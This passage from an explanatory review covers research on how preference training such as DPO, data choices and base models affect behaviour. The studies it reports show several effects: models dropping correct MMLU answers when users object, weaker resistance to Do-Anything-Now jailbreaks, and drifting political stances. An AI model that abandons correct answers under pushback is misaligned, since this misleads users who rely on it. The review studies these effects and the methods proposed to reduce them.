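Qwen3 0.6B is also an odd model to learn from. It almost never changed its answer when the user objected without naming another option, but it switched 59.1% of the time when the user named a wrong one, so it may repeat its letter until someone supplies another. The student trained on reversed labels answered 39.3% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint, and the student gave no readable answer in 21% of its replies. Reversing the labels is therefore useful as an experiment but not as a way to fix the behavior.

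### Other objectives on the same pairs

To find out whether DPO was special, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on the full OLMo 3 preference data with six other contrastive objectives, which push the model toward the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones. These include two forms of APO, as well as SimPO and ORPO, which don't use a reference model. The team also ran SFT on the chosen responses alone.

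| Objective on the full preference data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
| DPO (official) | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The official DPO stage raised capitulation by 19.1 points, and SFT on the same chosen responses raised it by 8.8. The remaining 10.3 points are the effect of the objective, as defined earlier. The split is approximate, partly because the SFT run used five times DPO's learning rate.

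Some of the high rates cover only part of the test, because nearly half of the model's second replies after APO-Down, and about a quarter after IPO, had no readable letter. KTO, SimPO and ORPO produced far fewer such replies and also matched or exceeded DPO. The result therefore holds for contrastive training in general on these data.

The rise under SFT is harder to explain. Qwen3 32B, which wrote about half of the chosen responses, capitulated only slightly more often than the SFT checkpoint, so copying it should have changed little. Some of the 23 models in the GPT-judged pool may capitulate more often.

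### The same objective on Tülu 3

The official DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, but had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Capitulation rose to 27.0%. DPO on the complete OLMo 3 preference data gave 28.6%.

The official model and the model trained on the new responses started from the same weights and used the same prompts and DPO, so the 20-point gap between them comes mainly from the responses. Training settings may account for a little of it, since the paper lists only the OLMo 3 settings for its DPO runs. The experiment also shows that the base model can't be the main reason DPO appeared to help Tülu 3 and harm OLMo 3 in the earlier comparison of released checkpoints, because delta-learning pairs affect both models in much the same way.

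The rise in capitulation came from applying a contrastive objective, DPO, to pairs whose chosen and rejected writers differ in a particular way. Neither the data nor the objective explains the rise alone. DPO raised capitulation, lowered it or did not change it depending on who wrote the responses, and the same chosen responses had about twice as much effect through DPO as through SFT.

The results above are for bare objections. When the user named a wrong option, the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint gave in almost every time, and every retrained version gave in at least 93% of the time except the three whose chosen responses came from Qwen3 0.6B. In Tülu 3, the delta-learning pairs lowered this rate to 59.7%, about as much as the official pairs did. Delta learning therefore did not make the model more likely to give in to pushback in general.

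Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers that capitulate about equally often, or letting a judge select from a large pool of models. The second option reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the GPT-judged half of the OLMo 3 data still raised capitulation by 8.6 points.

### The search for the responsible examples

If a small group of sycophantic pairs caused the rise, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues looked for such a group in several ways.

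Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by a model's ratings left 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact. The assistant doesn't drop a correct answer in any of them. A judge model then scored how far each response endorses a position that the user has taken. The average was 0.501 for chosen responses and 0.511 for rejected ones. When the user's position was false and only one of the two responses endorsed it, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time, so the pairs mostly discourage sycophancy where it is visible.

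Next, they averaged the change in the model's activations between the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the test exchanges. For each training pair, they computed the difference between the activations on the chosen and rejected responses, then removed the pairs whose difference pointed most nearly in the same direction as that average change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 had only a weak effect.

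They also tried training on the worst pairs instead of removing them. They wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, measured how much it raised the probability of each response, and picked the 25,000 delta-learning pairs in which it most favored the chosen response over the rejected one. Training on these pairs raised capitulation less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did. With Ai2's own settings, there was no difference. The method did work on an older preference dataset whose pairs did not follow delta learning, so it can find a signal.

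Random subsets of the delta-learning data provide more direct evidence that the signal is spread out.

| Delta-learning pairs used | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | All (about 125,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% | 38.1% |

Capitulation grows steadily with the number of pairs, as one would expect if each pair contributed a little. Blank and colleagues add that because 75,000 pairs suffice to match the official checkpoint, a developer could remove over 70% of the preference data without changing the behavior. That is true only if the remaining pairs all come from the delta-learning part. A random 75,000 pairs from the whole dataset would be about half GPT-judged and would probably have a smaller effect.

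### Changing what the model learns from the pairs

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the search and also found almost nothing. A judge model labeled less than 1% of the pairs sycophantic, and more of the flagged responses were rejected than chosen. Their sycophancy direction filtered better than the one Blank and colleagues had used, but removing 30,000 pairs with it still lowered capitulation only slightly. The words that activated this direction most strongly in the training data looked much like those that activated a random direction.

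They therefore left the pairs alone and added a term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer and $v$ is a direction for sycophancy computed from the SFT checkpoint. The function $\nu$ measures how much the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one depends on the part of $z$ along $v$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy, but the penalty discourages it from using that representation to tell the two responses apart.

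The best version kept OLMo 3 7B's capitulation rate close to the SFT checkpoint's and achieved nearly all of DPO's improvement on six benchmarks. Steering the model along the direction during training worked moderately well. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward for each example, and adding a prompt during training to account for the behavior did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both capitulation and benchmark gains.

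Blank and colleagues had concluded that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself, not a side effect. The penalty's success counts against that, because it shows that the model can keep most of its gains without the rise in capitulation. Preference learning on these pairs increases capitulation when nothing in the loss opposes the increase.

The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. This matters because Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 and 8 billion parameters and caution that the mechanism may not fully explain sycophancy in larger ones. But Fel and colleagues measured capitulation with the same kind of MMLU exchange, so their result may not extend to flattery or to deference in open-ended advice.

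### Jailbreaks and political stances

If students learn the differences between their teachers, they should pick up other habits too. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on the Tülu 3 students they had trained with pairs from small models. The SFT checkpoint averaged 93.2. After DPO on the new pairs, the averages ranged from 85.5 to 92.6, compared with 87.3 after DPO on the official pairs. GPT-4o rated the official pairs without scoring safety, but it judged none of the new pairs, so its ratings can't be the only reason the official DPO stage lowered Tülu 3's safety scores. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all these runs share.

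On the jailbreak test Do-Anything-Now, the students don't consistently follow their teachers. Qwen2.5 3B resisted 49.0% of these prompts and the 1.5B model 77.7%. When a student was trained to prefer the 3B model's responses, its resistance fell from 87.7% to 62.3%, as the difference between its teachers would predict. But Llama 3.2 3B was more resistant than the 1B model (95.0% against 87.0%), and the resistance of a student trained to prefer the 3B model's responses also fell, to 73.0%. A difference between teachers on some behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will move in the same direction.

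Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied a different behavior, the position a model takes on contested subjects, and varied both the data and the objective. They started from base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

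SFT moved the models toward the positions in its examples, though neither dataset's developers meant to teach opinions. GPT-4o labeled 72.3% of the immigration examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, supportive. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. Training it on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and the share of neutral answers by 1 point.

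The team then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback (AI-rated responses) and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of human choices). They used DPO, SimPO and PPO as objectives. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a separate reward model on the pairs and penalizes movement away from the SFT checkpoint. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which understates some of their own figures. On climate change, UltraFeedback raised the share of supporting answers by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

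They argue that the changes were mostly small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response was labeled as chosen, the share of supporting answers on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and none under PPO. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposing immigration, because the SFT checkpoint had rarely taken that position.

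The lesson is the same as in the heading experiment, with one difference. SimPO raised capitulation more than DPO did in Blank and colleagues' study, but shifted positions less than a third as far as DPO in Bhatia and colleagues'. Differences in settings could explain this, but a ranking of objectives based on one behavior can't be applied to another. PPO's result also shows that "preference training" is too broad a label. With the usual penalty on departures from the SFT checkpoint, PPO can leave a behavior in place even when every preference pair contradicts it. A weaker penalty let the positions move further.

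### Swapping the base model and the SFT data

All these experiments start from one or more fixed models and change the training that follows. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also measured what the base model contributes. They trained each of two base models, OLMo 7B (an early member of the family) and Google's T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan. They call this cross-tuning, and they repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

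The 12 resulting models were tested for 32 cognitive biases. For anchoring, for example, each model was asked what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without a preceding question that mentioned 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and a model's 32 scores form its profile.

Models had more similar profiles when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. The team measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group lie close together and far from other groups. Grouping by base model gave a score of 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The team found the same pattern in models that other developers had trained from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

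Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Pretraining does look like a stronger influence than fine-tuning, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap heavily and the base model is far from determining the bias profile. The design may also favor the base model, because the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This is less of a concern because the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text.

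Swapping a stage's data or objective is more common than repeating the training with different seeds. For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another a much higher one, even though the base model, data and settings were the same. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the original developers' models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A single run can therefore give a misleading score for an individual bias even when the overall profile is fairly stable.

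Blank and colleagues report one run for each combination of teachers and objective. Their largest effects, such as the gap between the original and reversed labels, are far too big to come from variation between random seeds, and the runs with different teachers partly serve as repetitions. Smaller gaps, such as the one between DPO at 31.6% and KTO at 33.6%, could disappear with another seed.

Researchers have also retrained only a few narrow behaviors in this way: whether a model changes its answer letter after an objection, how many headings it uses, what position it takes on a list of topics, and how it answers bias questionnaires. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and co-authors, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that SFT's dominance extends to safety. It does not extend to capitulation in OLMo 3, where DPO on data from one pair of teachers tripled the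 capitulation rate measured after SFT.
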